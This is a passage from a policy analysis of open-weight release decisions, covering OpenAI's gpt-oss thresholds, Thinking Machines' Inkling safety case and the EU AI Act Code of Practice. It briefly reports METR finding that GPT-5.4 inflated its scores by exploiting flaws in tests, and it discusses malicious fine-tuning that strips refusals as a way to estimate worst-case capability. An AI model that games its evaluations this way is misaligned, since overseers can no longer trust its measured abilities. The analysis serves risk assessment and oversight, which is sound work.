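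METR would prefer developers to publish defined thresholds and not revise them for each new model. It accepts that this is difficult when a developer adds new benchmarks, as OpenAI did here. As a compromise, it suggests that developers update their thresholds regularly and share them with the public or outside reviewers before running any test that uses them.

### The case for judgement over a fixed cut-off

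There are good reasons not to let a single number decide a release. A cut-off is only as reliable as the test behind it. If OpenAI had bound itself to a score on the faulty version of ProtocolQA, it would have applied its rule to inflated results. Someone also has to judge what a score on a harmless stand-in task means for a novice trying to make a weapon.

Scores also depend on how testers run the model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute tested a model on attacks against a simulated network. Letting the model process 100 million tokens (short pieces of words) instead of 10 million improved performance by up to 59 percent, and performance was still rising at the higher limit. OpenAI says such a score should count only as a lower bound. The same model could pass or fail a cut-off depending on when the testers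 stopped.

Further checking can lower a score as well. METR first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person roughly 13 hours. METR lowered the estimate to about six hours after its staff found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests. A developer with a cut-off at ten hours would have reached opposite conclusions before and after that check.

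Judgement can lead a company to be more cautious than its test scores require. In August 2026, OpenAI said that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an unreleased model.

These arguments support using judgement, but not keeping the thresholds secret. A developer could publish the scores it treats as warning signs, let a body such as the Safety Advisory Group depart from them, and explain each departure. Keeping the thresholds secret would not stop a developer from tuning its tests to get the answer it wants, because the developer already knows them.

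In its 2026 guidance for outside evaluators, OpenAI recommends that reports state which claim a test is meant to support, how the testers set up the model, how much computing power they allowed, and how they checked that the result was valid. Following this advice would make scores much easier to interpret. But OpenAI does not recommend reporting the score at which a developer would change its decision, which METR had asked for.

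OpenAI has had chances to revisit the question. In May 2026, it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its legal obligations in the European Union and California, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). By August it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A new version could include the thresholds, or at least a commitment to show them to reviewers before testing.

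### Ryan Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was not convinced that gpt-oss was below OpenAI's High threshold for biological and similar weapons. In comments posted online after the release, he guessed that there was perhaps a 25 percent chance that the model would in retrospect meet the threshold, and a 35 percent chance that o3 would. He did not derive these personal estimates from a model or a new test. The o3 estimate matters to the release because OpenAI's argument depended on o3 being below High.

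Greenblatt had few complaints about the review itself and thought OpenAI had chosen its outside experts reasonably. He thought its elicitation was reasonable for a low or moderate effort, and he accepted that the tests were fairly strong evidence that gpt-oss would not help with biological weapons much more than other open-weight models. But he did not think they ruled out High capability. He considered the absolute level of risk more important than the comparison with other models, because comparing each release only with its rivals could lead to a race to the bottom. He was unsure what the reviewers thought of OpenAI's overall interpretation. According to METR's later account, OpenAI had not asked it to judge this.

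One of his main uncertainties was how well OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the original training data. He saw no substantial drop in the model's biology scores, even in virology, where he would have hoped for a large one. He guessed that the filtering had done very little, but gave a 40 percent chance that it had a big effect.

Greenblatt estimated that the release would cause about 2,000 additional deaths from bioterrorism in expectation. This is an average weighted by probability, so it could reflect a small chance of a very large attack. He still thought the release would reduce deaths over the longer term. One benefit he expected was better research at Redwood and similar organisations. He tentatively supported the release but was reluctant to endorse it because of the deaths it might cause.

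Others in the discussion doubted that the scores were good evidence of danger. One argued that gpt-oss did well on familiar benchmarks but poorly on unusual ones, and invented facts too often to pose much risk. Greenblatt found this plausible. Another, who had worked in a laboratory, said that written tests don't measure manual skills such as handling a pipette without contaminating a sample.

Greenblatt weighed the expected harm against the expected benefits, so he could support the release while thinking there was a one-in-four chance that the model qualified as High. Under OpenAI's framework, the rating determines the decision, and the company has not said how likely a High rating would have to be for it to treat gpt-oss as cautiously as ChatGPT agent.

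## Thinking Machines' decision to release Inkling

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. It released the weights of its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026 and those of a smaller model, Inkling-Small, on 30 July. Both models accept text, images and audio. Inkling has 975 billion parameters and Inkling-Small has 276 billion.

OpenAI had asked whether gpt-oss reached a fixed level of danger, and then how much it would add to what other open-weight models could do. Thinking Machines relied mainly on the second question, as it explained on 31 July in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, after both sets of weights were out. Because neither model was among the most capable available, the company asked whether releasing the weights "would add material incremental risk" beyond existing open-weight models. It concluded that this was unlikely,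 based on its own tests, tests by four outside organisations, and a study of fine-tuned copies.

### Internal and external tests

The company's own tests had three parts. The first tested what the models knew about hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and whether they could use that knowledge in realistic settings. The second used direct requests for harmful content and tasks in which the models could misuse tools. The third paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. Thinking Machines says both models performed in line with other open-weight models on all three.

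The outside organisations had early access to Inkling, and each had a separate remit:

| Tester | What it looked for |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | General misuse, judged against the company's rules for the model's behaviour |
| Handshake AI | Harm to vulnerable users, including suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety |
| FAR.AI | Dangerous capabilities in CBRN and cybersecurity |
| Apollo Research | Loss of control, including scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested |

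Only FAR.AI was asked to test for the capabilities that worst-case fine-tuning is meant to measure. Thinking Machines summarizes all four sets of results in one sentence, reporting that the testers found no capabilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond existing open-weight models or, "where relevant", did not find the safeguards meaningfully weaker. For open weights, a finding about safeguards matters much less than one about capabilities. The company doesn't say which testers reached which conclusion, and the post includes nothing from the testers' own reports.

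### The fine-tuning study

Thinking Machines acknowledges that refusals are not "a durable safeguard" for an open-weight model. It therefore trained copies of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran its CBRN and cybersecurity tests on them. It reports that the copies gave no new uplift (extra help to someone trying to cause harm) and remained comparable to existing open-weight models.

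The company has published no scores for these copies in the post or in either model card. It also does not name the models it compared them with, the tools it gave them, or the kind of attacker it had in mind.

The company describes the study as an attempt to elicit worst-case capabilities, and cites the paper by Wallace and colleagues as an example of how fine-tuning can reveal a model's "true capability ceilings". But the copies it describes are versions of the model with refusals suppressed, and it doesn't mention training them in biology or hacking, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The study therefore leaves out what an attacker could teach the model.

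This may not have made much difference. Training gpt-oss on hacking barely raised its scores, and most of its gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding a browser. If Inkling is similar, a refusal-suppressed copy with a browser would come close to the worst case, but Thinking Machines doesn't say whether its copies had a browser. The company also advertises Inkling as a good model to fine-tune. Its launch post, *Inkling*, says that training results suggest the model is "capable of rapidly learning from fine-tuning", which could help an attacker as much as a customer.

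Readers also can't tell whether the company suppressed refusals in the models it used for comparison. If it didn't, some of those models' scores would have been artificially low, and the finding that Inkling was only comparable to them would be more reassuring.

### Why matching existing models was not enough

Thinking Machines says that finding a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous capabilities is "important but not sufficient", because two models may have the same knowledge while one is much easier to use for harm. The company also considered whether Inkling's image and audio handling, customisability or accessibility could make harmful capabilities easier to use. It gives no separate findings on these factors, but some of its other published figures are relevant to them.

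Unlike gpt-oss, which handles only text, Inkling can also process images, such as a photograph of an experiment. Other open-weight models could already do this, and some did it better. On MMMU Pro, a benchmark of questions that involve images, Thinking Machines reports scores of 73.5 percent for Inkling and 79 percent for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. Inkling has a clear lead in audio, where it scored 56.6 percent on one benchmark against 24.3 percent for Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni, but that advantage seems unlikely to matter much to someone building a weapon.

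For the launch, Thinking Machines had Inkling fine-tune itself to avoid using the letter "e". The model wrote the training job, ran it and checked the result in about 27 minutes. It did this on Tinker, the company's hosted fine-tuning service, but people who download the weights can fine-tune Inkling on their own machines.

Those machines are expensive, at least for the larger model. Even a compressed version of Inkling needs 600 gigabytes of graphics memory, or four of Nvidia's B300 processors, according to Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026). A compressed Inkling-Small fits on one B300, according to the company's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026). The smaller model is almost as capable. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 40 points on a general index, against 41 for Inkling,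 and found no open model of its size or smaller that scored higher. But DeepSeek V4 Flash, which is only slightly larger at 284 billion parameters, also scored 40, so Inkling-Small did little to reduce the hardware needed for that level of general ability.

These figures support Thinking Machines' conclusion better than its own explanation does. The company argues that neither model meaningfully broadens access to dangerous capabilities, because models "of comparable or greater strength" can already be downloaded. But it has already said that strength alone is not sufficient, so it would also have to show that the existing models are about as easy to run and adapt.

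The difference will matter more for small models. In November 2026 the company released the weights of Inkling 2 Mini, which take up about 20 gigabytes and run on a Mac with 32 gigabytes of memory, according to *20 ГБ и ноутбук* (2026), a report by the Russian technology site iXBT. Evidence that such a model is no more dangerous than one that needs a server would reveal little about how much it adds to what a person with only a laptop can do.

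### The model and the ecosystem

Thinking Machines' general approach to release is to ask whether the model is safe and whether the ecosystem is ready for it, meaning the people and organisations that would have to cope with misuse. To judge safety, the company asks which harmful tasks the model can complete, how accessible the model is, and what happens if someone removes its guardrails. It considers the ecosystem ready if there are several layers of defence, such as organisations that patch their systems early or catch attacks in progress, and researchers who use AI to build defensive tools.

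Defenders need access to capable models to prepare for them, but wider access also lets more people misuse them. Thinking Machines proposes staged release to manage this conflict. Early API access would let defenders find and patch weaknesses, and hosted fine-tuning could follow before the release of weights.

At each step, the company's rule is to "choose the most open option the evidence supports". A model does not automatically progress to open weights, and one the company holds back today might become safe to release once defences improve. The decision therefore depends on timing as well as on the model's test results.

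The rule is still too vague for an outsider to predict a decision from it. Thinking Machines calls its post "a high-level framework, not a complete release standard". The company has not yet decided what evidence would justify moving to the next stage, how to treat uncertainty, what should pause a release, or how to measure whether the ecosystem is ready. It promises a more detailed framework with stop conditions. In the post, the company sets no capability level at which it would refuse to publish weights, so the framework has no equivalent of OpenAI's High threshold.

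Thinking Machines released Inkling's weights on the day it launched the model, without a period of hosted access first. Its main evidence that the ecosystem was ready was that defenders were "already contending with models at or above this level". Even if so, that doesn't show that they were coping. This evidence is also a comparison with existing models, so for Inkling, asking whether the ecosystem was ready added little to that comparison.

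### What a reader can check

The only safety scores in the two model cards come from FORTRESS and StrongREJECT, which test whether a model refuses harmful requests. On the adversarial part of FORTRESS, Thinking Machines reports scores of 78 percent for Inkling, 65.6 percent for Kimi K2.6 and 36 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The company said at launch that Inkling had the strongest built-in safeguards of any open-weight model it had compared on this benchmark. Its card for Inkling-Small, published two weeks later, lists a higher score, 86.3 percent, for the open-weight model MiniMax M2.7.

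These scores give almost no information about the worst case, because they measure the behaviour that the company removed for its fine-tuning study.

General benchmarks give some indirect support to the claim that Inkling added little risk. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, a 975B parameter model* reports that Artificial Analysis ranked Inkling first among open-weight models from American companies but behind the best Chinese ones. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work in a command-line terminal, Inkling scored 63.8 percent and Z.AI's GLM 5.2 scored 82.7 percent. Hacking draws on many of the same skills, so Inkling is unlikely to be much better at it than GLM 5.2.

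The inference is weaker for biology. Thinking Machines suggests that much dangerous biological knowledge comes from particular documents in the training data and can't be worked out by general reasoning. If so, two models with the same general ability could differ a lot in biology, depending on what their developers filtered out. In its model cards, the company mentions filtering training data "to advance safety or other objectives" but doesn't say whether it removed hazardous biological information.

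Outsiders can now download both models and run their own tests, which the company encourages, though too late to affect the release.

### The two-week wait for Inkling-Small

When Thinking Machines launched Inkling on 15 July, it also previewed Inkling-Small. It said it was finishing tests of the smaller model and would release the weights "once that work is complete". It released them 15 days later. The company reported, in almost the same words it had used for Inkling, that Inkling-Small did not present a risk of material uplift beyond what was already available in open-weight models.

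Thinking Machines also gave the preview version two more weeks of reinforcement learning on coding tasks, according to *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026). The model's reported score on Terminal-Bench rose from 52.7 to 64.7 percent, while its score on the adversarial part of FORTRESS fell from 75.6 to 71.6 percent. The released model was therefore better at coding than the preview and somewhat less likely to refuse harmful requests.

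The company doesn't say in its post or model card which version it and its testers examined, or whether it made the fine-tuned copies before or after the extra training. This matters because coding skill is relevant to hacking. The released model still scored well below GLM 5.2 on Terminal-Bench, so the extra training probably didn't overturn the comparison with existing models. But the two weeks are poor evidence that safety testing delayed the release, because the company also used them to improve the model.

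### The company's interest in fine-tuning

Thinking Machines hopes to make money from Tinker and the hosting around it rather than from the model itself, according to The Indian Express' *What is Thinking Machines’ first AI model ‘Inkling’*. It offered Inkling on Tinker at half price for a limited time after the launch. Open weights can attract customers who want to adapt a model and keep the result, so the company had a commercial reason to conclude that Inkling was safe to publish. It published too little about the fine-tuning study for anyone else to check that conclusion.

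Thinking Machines can also delay a release as a precaution at less cost than a developer with no fine-tuning service, because it can earn money from customers who fine-tune the model on Tinker before it publishes the weights. It did this on 5 November 2026, when it launched a more capable model on Tinker with closed weights. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) said the company intended to publish the weights the following week, after external safety testing. Until then, customers could not download the versions they had fine-tuned.

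This was closer to the staged release the company had described in July, but a week is a short time to study misuse or prepare defences. Mistral released the weights for Mistral Large 4 three weeks after API access. Thinking Machines also named the week of the release before the outside tests were complete, which suggests it expected the model to pass.

Releasing Inkling 2 Small is also harder to justify on the grounds that people can already download stronger models. In Thinking Machines' own comparison of five models, it came second on four of six coding and research benchmarks. The company had written in July that its approach would need to change as its models neared the frontier.

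## The EU Code of Practice and open-weight models

OpenAI and Thinking Machines each set its own criteria for publishing a model's weights. In the European Union, developers of the most capable models also have legal duties under the AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet these duties. A developer that follows it must define unacceptable risk in advance, check the model against that definition before release, and send its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

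### Which open-weight models the Act covers

The Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), uploading a model to a public repository for download counts as placing it on the market. The guidelines don't bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

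The European Commission's *Article 53* lists four basic duties. Developers must keep technical documentation for the authorities, including test results. They must tell companies that build products on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

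A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties and from appointing a representative. To qualify, it must publish the weights with information on the model's architecture and use, and let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. Some open-weight models don't qualify because their licences limit use to research or require an extra agreement once a product has a certain number of users. A developer can still qualify if it prohibits uses that pose a significant risk to public safety.

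The exemption does not apply if the model has systemic risk, which the Act defines as large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. A model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that they do if training the model took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations as having systemic risk.

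A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, which can be before training starts. The developer may use benchmark results or forecasts to argue that the model is an exception, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards remove the risk, and this is a sensible position for open-weight models.

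The European Commission says "most advanced" does not refer to a fixed level of capability, so what counts as most advanced changes as models improve. An open-weight model well behind the frontier could therefore fall outside the class even if it has dangerous capabilities that would have put it there a year earlier. OpenAI's High threshold in biology, by contrast, has a fixed baseline.

### A voluntary code and its signatories

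Thirteen independent experts drew up the Code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter applies only to those with systemic risk.

The European Commission has accepted the Code as an adequate way to show compliance, and offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, they must explain why their own methods are adequate, and the Commission then assesses the explanation.

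In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Mistral, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta had announced in 2025 that it would not sign, as Euronews reported in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.AI and Thinking Machines were not on the list either.

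Most of the companies whose open-weight models OpenAI and Thinking Machines used for comparison have therefore made none of the chapter's commitments. Those whose models have systemic risk must still follow the Act itself, which is much less specific. The European Union's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) requires them to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, conduct and document adversarial testing, and assess and mitigate systemic risks. It doesn't mention fine-tuning in these duties.

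### Taking a model through the Safety and Security chapter

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out the steps a signatory must follow if, for example, it is training a language model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and wants to publish the weights.

Under Measure 1.1, the company must adopt a Safety and Security Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. The framework explains how the company will decide whether a risk is acceptable. Measure 4.1 requires the company to define measurable risk tiers based on what the model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, and the company must describe the safeguards it would need at each tier. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days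 of adopting it (Measure 1.4).

Next, the company identifies the risks. Measure 2.1 always includes four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- help with large-scale cyberattacks
- loss of human control over a model
- manipulation of large groups or powerful decision-makers

For each risk, the company develops scenarios of how the harm could happen (Measure 2.2). An obvious scenario for an open-weight model is that someone downloads it, removes its refusals and trains it further in biology. Appendix 1.3 supports including this scenario because it lists release strategy and "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" as possible sources of risk.

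Under Measure 3.2 and Appendix 3.2, the company's efforts to draw out the model's capabilities in testing must at least match what the misusers in its scenarios could do. If the company expects a skilled team with a large computing budget, trying a few prompts won't be enough. Appendix 3.4 gives testers access to the version with the fewest safeguards and suggests at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations.

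The company must also have qualified outside evaluators test the model (Appendix 3.5), unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the company searched early and found no one qualified. A review of the company's methods, like the one METR did for gpt-oss, would probably not be enough by itself, because the evaluators have to run tests themselves.

The company then compares the results with its tiers. Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin in case the model's capabilities later improve, the tests missed some of them, or people get around the safeguards. Samwald and colleagues let the company choose the size of the margin but require it to justify the choice.

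Whether a company can release a model's weights can depend on which version it tests. In an example with invented numbers, the company sets a tier at 60 percent on a biology test and a margin of 8 points, so any score above 52 percent is unacceptable. The model as planned for release scores 20 percent because it refuses many questions. A refusal-suppressed variant scores 47 percent, and a copy trained further in biology scores 56 percent. The company could publish the weights based on either of the first two results, but not if it considers the third.

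If the risk is unacceptable, the company must not proceed (Measure 4.2). It has to hold the model back or restrict access as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. This is a firmer commitment than Thinking Machines' rule of choosing the most open option the evidence supports, because the Code requires the company to specify beforehand what would stop it. But the company chooses the tiers and the margin and decides for itself whether the risk is acceptable, and the chapter does not require the AI Office to approve a release.

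Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", given how the company will distribute the model. This is hard to satisfy with published weights, because people who download them can remove filters and trained refusals, both of which the measure lists as example safeguards. A company that can't find a robust safeguard has to show that the model would be acceptably safe without one.

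The examples also include staged access, such as withholding the weights at first. Samwald and colleagues set no minimum length for these stages, so the text doesn't rule out a gap as short as the three weeks Mistral left between API access and weights for Mistral Large 4.

### Who makes the decision

Commitment 8 covers responsibility for risk within the company. Measure 8.1 separates four roles: overseeing risk management, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that it is adequate. A company can satisfy the measure by assigning oversight to a board committee or independent body, risk management to executives who also run research or products, and monitoring to another executive who runs neither.

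This arrangement would let someone with no direct responsibility for the launch question a fine-tuning result, but Samwald and colleagues don't give that person a veto. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) focuses on Measure 8.1, on the grounds that this measure most needs clarification, and includes a detailed checklist for companies.

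### What goes into the Model Report

The company explains its decision to the AI Office in a Safety and Security Model Report. Much of what outsiders could not learn about gpt-oss or Inkling would belong in this document. A worst-case fine-tuning result would be relevant to several parts of it:

| Measure | What the company must provide | Where a worst-case fine-tuning result fits |
|---|---|---|
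| 7.1 | A description of the model, its versions and its expected uses | Background on how the released version differs from other versions |
| 7.2 | Why the risk is acceptable, the safety margin, when this reasoning would fail, and how the company decided | The distance between the worst-case score and the risk tier, and advances by attackers that could close it |
| 7.3 | Risk estimates, all relevant test results, elicitation methods, sample outputs, and safeguards with their limits | The scores, how testers trained the copy, and comparisons with the released version and human experts |
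| 7.4 | Available reports from outside evaluators, or the reason there were none | Any outside tests of the fine-tuned copy |
| 7.5 | Changes to the wider risk landscape | Evidence that the release would make new capabilities available to attackers |

Measure 7.3 is the most demanding for a company that has run such a test. The company must provide all results relevant to understanding the risk, along with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have brought out the model's full capability. Thinking Machines' public statement that its altered copies gave no new uplift would fall far short of these requirements. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail where their size and capacity require it.

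Under Measure 7.2, the company would have to say in advance what could invalidate its reasoning. For an open-weight model, that might be a cheaper way to train it on hazardous biology, or a new tool that makes it much better at hacking. Under Measure 7.6, the company has to update the report if one of these conditions occurs, the model's capabilities change materially, a serious incident occurs, or better test methods cast doubt on the original assessment.

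The company must also update the report for each of its most capable models on the market at least every six months. It can skip an update if nothing relevant has changed, if it is about to release a more capable model, or if the model is similar to one already judged safe. It sends each update to the AI Office within five business days of approving it.

The first report is due by the time the company places the model on the market (Measure 7.7). The company may take up to 15 more business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith, but it must send an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for proceeding and any changes to the risk landscape. The interim report need not include the test results, so a company could publish weights about three weeks before the AI Office sees the fine-tuning results.

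In a staged release, the model reaches the market when the company first offers it in the EU, which could be through an API. The report is due then, possibly weeks before the weights are published. Samwald and colleagues don't say whether publishing the weights later requires an update. It probably does, because Measure 7.6 applies when a model's use or "affordances" change materially, and Appendix 1.3 lists the release strategy under affordances. If publication counts as a deliberate change to the model, the company must complete the new assessment and update before publishing the weights. An explicit rule would be better, since the company can't reverse publication.

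The deadline also means that a company that tests a model, finds it too dangerous and shelves it may never have to file a Model Report. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, argues that the Act leaves a gap for unreleased models because its duties depend on placing a model on the market. The gap is narrower than that suggests, because developers must notify the Commission of large models during or before training, signatories must assess risks throughout development, and some internal uses count as placing a model on the market.

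### What the Code requires on fine-tuning

The EU Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) requires state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risk of underestimating a model's capabilities, and gives fine-tuning as one example of how to do this. It also requires developers to test whether safeguards withstand attack, and gives fine-tuning attacks as an example. But it never says that developers must train a dangerous copy of a model before publishing its weights.

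These two requirements call for different experiments. Under Appendix 3.3, testers examine whether someone can break a safeguard, and the testing must be more thorough the more the company's case for release depends on that safeguard. A company that relies on refusals would have to try hard to remove them. If it instead expects attackers to remove them, it could do less of this testing but would need stronger evidence under Appendix 3.2 that the model lacks dangerous capabilities even without its refusals.

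For open-weight models, there is a good argument that Appendix 3.2 implies that the company should train the model in a dangerous field. An attacker who downloads a model can train it on whatever they like, and the company has to match the attackers in its scenarios. Samwald and colleagues define "state of the art" as going beyond best practice, and OpenAI had published its malicious fine-tuning methods by August 2025. Samwald and colleagues also say that signatories should interpret the commitments in light of their purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risks.

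A company could object that the Code mentions fine-tuning only as an example, or that its scenarios involve novices who can't train a model. The second objection is weak for open weights, because a novice can download a version that someone more skilled has already trained. But the company chooses its scenarios, and "fine-tuning" could also mean training that only suppresses refusals. A signatory that did only that kind of training, as Thinking Machines appears to have done with Inkling, would have an arguable case that it had matched a capable attacker. That would be much harder to show if it had tested only the model as released.

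The Code is clearer about the duty to report worst-case fine-tuning results than about the duty to run the tests. If a company fine-tunes a copy of its model to be dangerous and the result bears on systemic risk, it has to include that result in the Model Report. A company that skips the test still has to describe its elicitation and defend its safety margin, but it avoids having a bad score to report. The AI Office could reduce this advantage by treating missing fine-tuning tests as a reason to demand a larger margin.

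### Comparing a model with one already judged safe

Appendix 2 lets a company do less if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. The existing model can serve as the reference if it was on the market before the Code's publication, or if its developer has completed the full assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent a Model Report to the AI Office. The company also needs enough information about the reference model, and there must be no other good reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

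The new model has to meet three conditions. The company must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause the harm. The model must score no higher than the reference on every relevant benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error or small gains that don't materially increase risk. It must also have no known differences from the reference in capabilities, safeguards or other features that could materially increase the risk.

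A company that can show all this for a given risk doesn't have to use outside evaluators for that risk before release, or give outside evaluators free access to the model afterwards. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the company can also skip the routine six-monthly updates. It still has to assess the model and file a report justifying the comparison. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped.

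OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o3 resembles this route but would probably not satisfy it. OpenAI knew o3 well, and o3 was on the market before the Code was published. But OpenAI hosted o3, whereas anyone can retrain gpt-oss, and that could materially increase the risk even if both models had identical scores.

Thinking Machines compared Inkling with other companies' open-weight models, but downloading those models' weights doesn't provide all the information needed for a full risk assessment, such as how the companies filtered their training data. A recent model from a company that hasn't signed the Code is also unlikely to have a Model Report. So a model would not qualify for the lighter treatment just because its developer claims it adds little to what people can already download.

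A company could most easily use this route by comparing a new open-weight model with its own previous one. Small gains could then accumulate, because each new model might become the reference for the next. Wallace and colleagues warned about a similar drift across successive open-weight releases. The AI Office can object under the condition that there be no other grounds for concern, but Samwald and colleagues set no limit on how many times a company can repeat the comparison.

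### The exemption from security rules

Commitment 6 requires companies to protect a model's weights from theft. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model.

This marginal-risk rule excuses the company only from securing the weights. The company still has to test the model, judge the risk and file a report. Samwald and colleagues don't specify how to compare capabilities when, for example, a model is weaker overall but stronger in biology.

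A company that plans to publish more capable weights has to protect them until they are public, including during any period when it offers the model only through an API. A theft during that period would take away the company's chance to delay or cancel publication.

### When someone who modifies a model becomes its provider

Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model doesn't usually take on the developer's duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines, they become the provider of a new model only if they significantly change the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is using more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. If they can't know or estimate that amount and the original has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP.

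For the hypothetical model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, someone would have to use more than 10²⁵ FLOP on the modification. The resulting model would also count as having systemic risk, so they would have to notify the Commission and take on the duties for such models.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the computing power limit. Removing a model's refusals takes far less. METR's example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss and publishes the result would probably also fall well below the limit, unless the retraining is enormous. Computing power is a reasonable measure of how much new material a model has learned, but a poor measure of how much more dangerous it has become. The Commission calls the limit indicative, so it could make exceptions, but it hasn't said when a modification that uses little computing power would count.

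As a result, the original developer is often the only one with a legal duty to think about dangerous versions of its model. In its guidelines, the Commission explains the one-third rule partly by saying that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such large modifications would change the risk. That suggests the developer should foresee the effects of smaller ones, which include most of the fine-tuning that attackers are likely to do.

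### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these powers include requesting information, obtaining access to models and recalling them. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) reports that fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

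The AI Office has also opened an anonymous channel for people who work with developers. An employee could use it to report that a company had left a bad fine-tuning result out of its Model Report. The office has opened another for companies that build on a model and suspect its provider of breaking the rules. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected more corrective orders than large fines in the first year.

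The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Huxiu reports that this was the day Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen confirmed the requests.

Accounts also differ on what the AI Office asked and whom. Mondaq describes two sets of requests, one to developers of advanced models about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and another to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) instead reports that the Commission was reviewing answers on safety and security from more than 30 companies, including Chinese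 ones. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, writes that those with systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

The requests are not findings that anyone broke the law. Mondaq mentions no action over a particular open-weight model, and the Commission has not published the recipients' names. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it has asked any developer about fine-tuning tests or a decision to release weights.

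If a company's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. This should be easier with an open-weight model than with a hosted one, because the AI Office can download the weights and fine-tune its own copy. It could then check the developer's worst-case estimate without relying on the company for access, though only after release.

### What stays confidential and what a recall can do

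The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except where national security law requires them, but the public may see much less. Under Measure 10.2, the company publishes a summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". It can remove sensitive commercial information or details that would weaken its safeguards, and the summary needs only a high-level description of the results. If the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer, the company doesn't have to publish a summary.

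The Code therefore partly solves the problem METR had with OpenAI's undisclosed thresholds. A signatory has to explain its risk tiers to the AI Office before release, and the Office can compare them with the later test results. Outside researchers may still be unable to make that comparison. The AI Act requires the authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they obtain, so the AI Office can't publish everything it learns.

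Once a model's weights are public, the AI Office has limited options if it concludes that the model is too dangerous. Measure 4.2 lists withdrawal and recall among the steps a company may have to take, but Samwald and colleagues don't explain what recall would mean for copies already downloaded. The company can stop offering the weights, but neither it nor the Commission can delete the copies on other people's computers.

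## Mistral Large 4 and the three weeks between API access and weights

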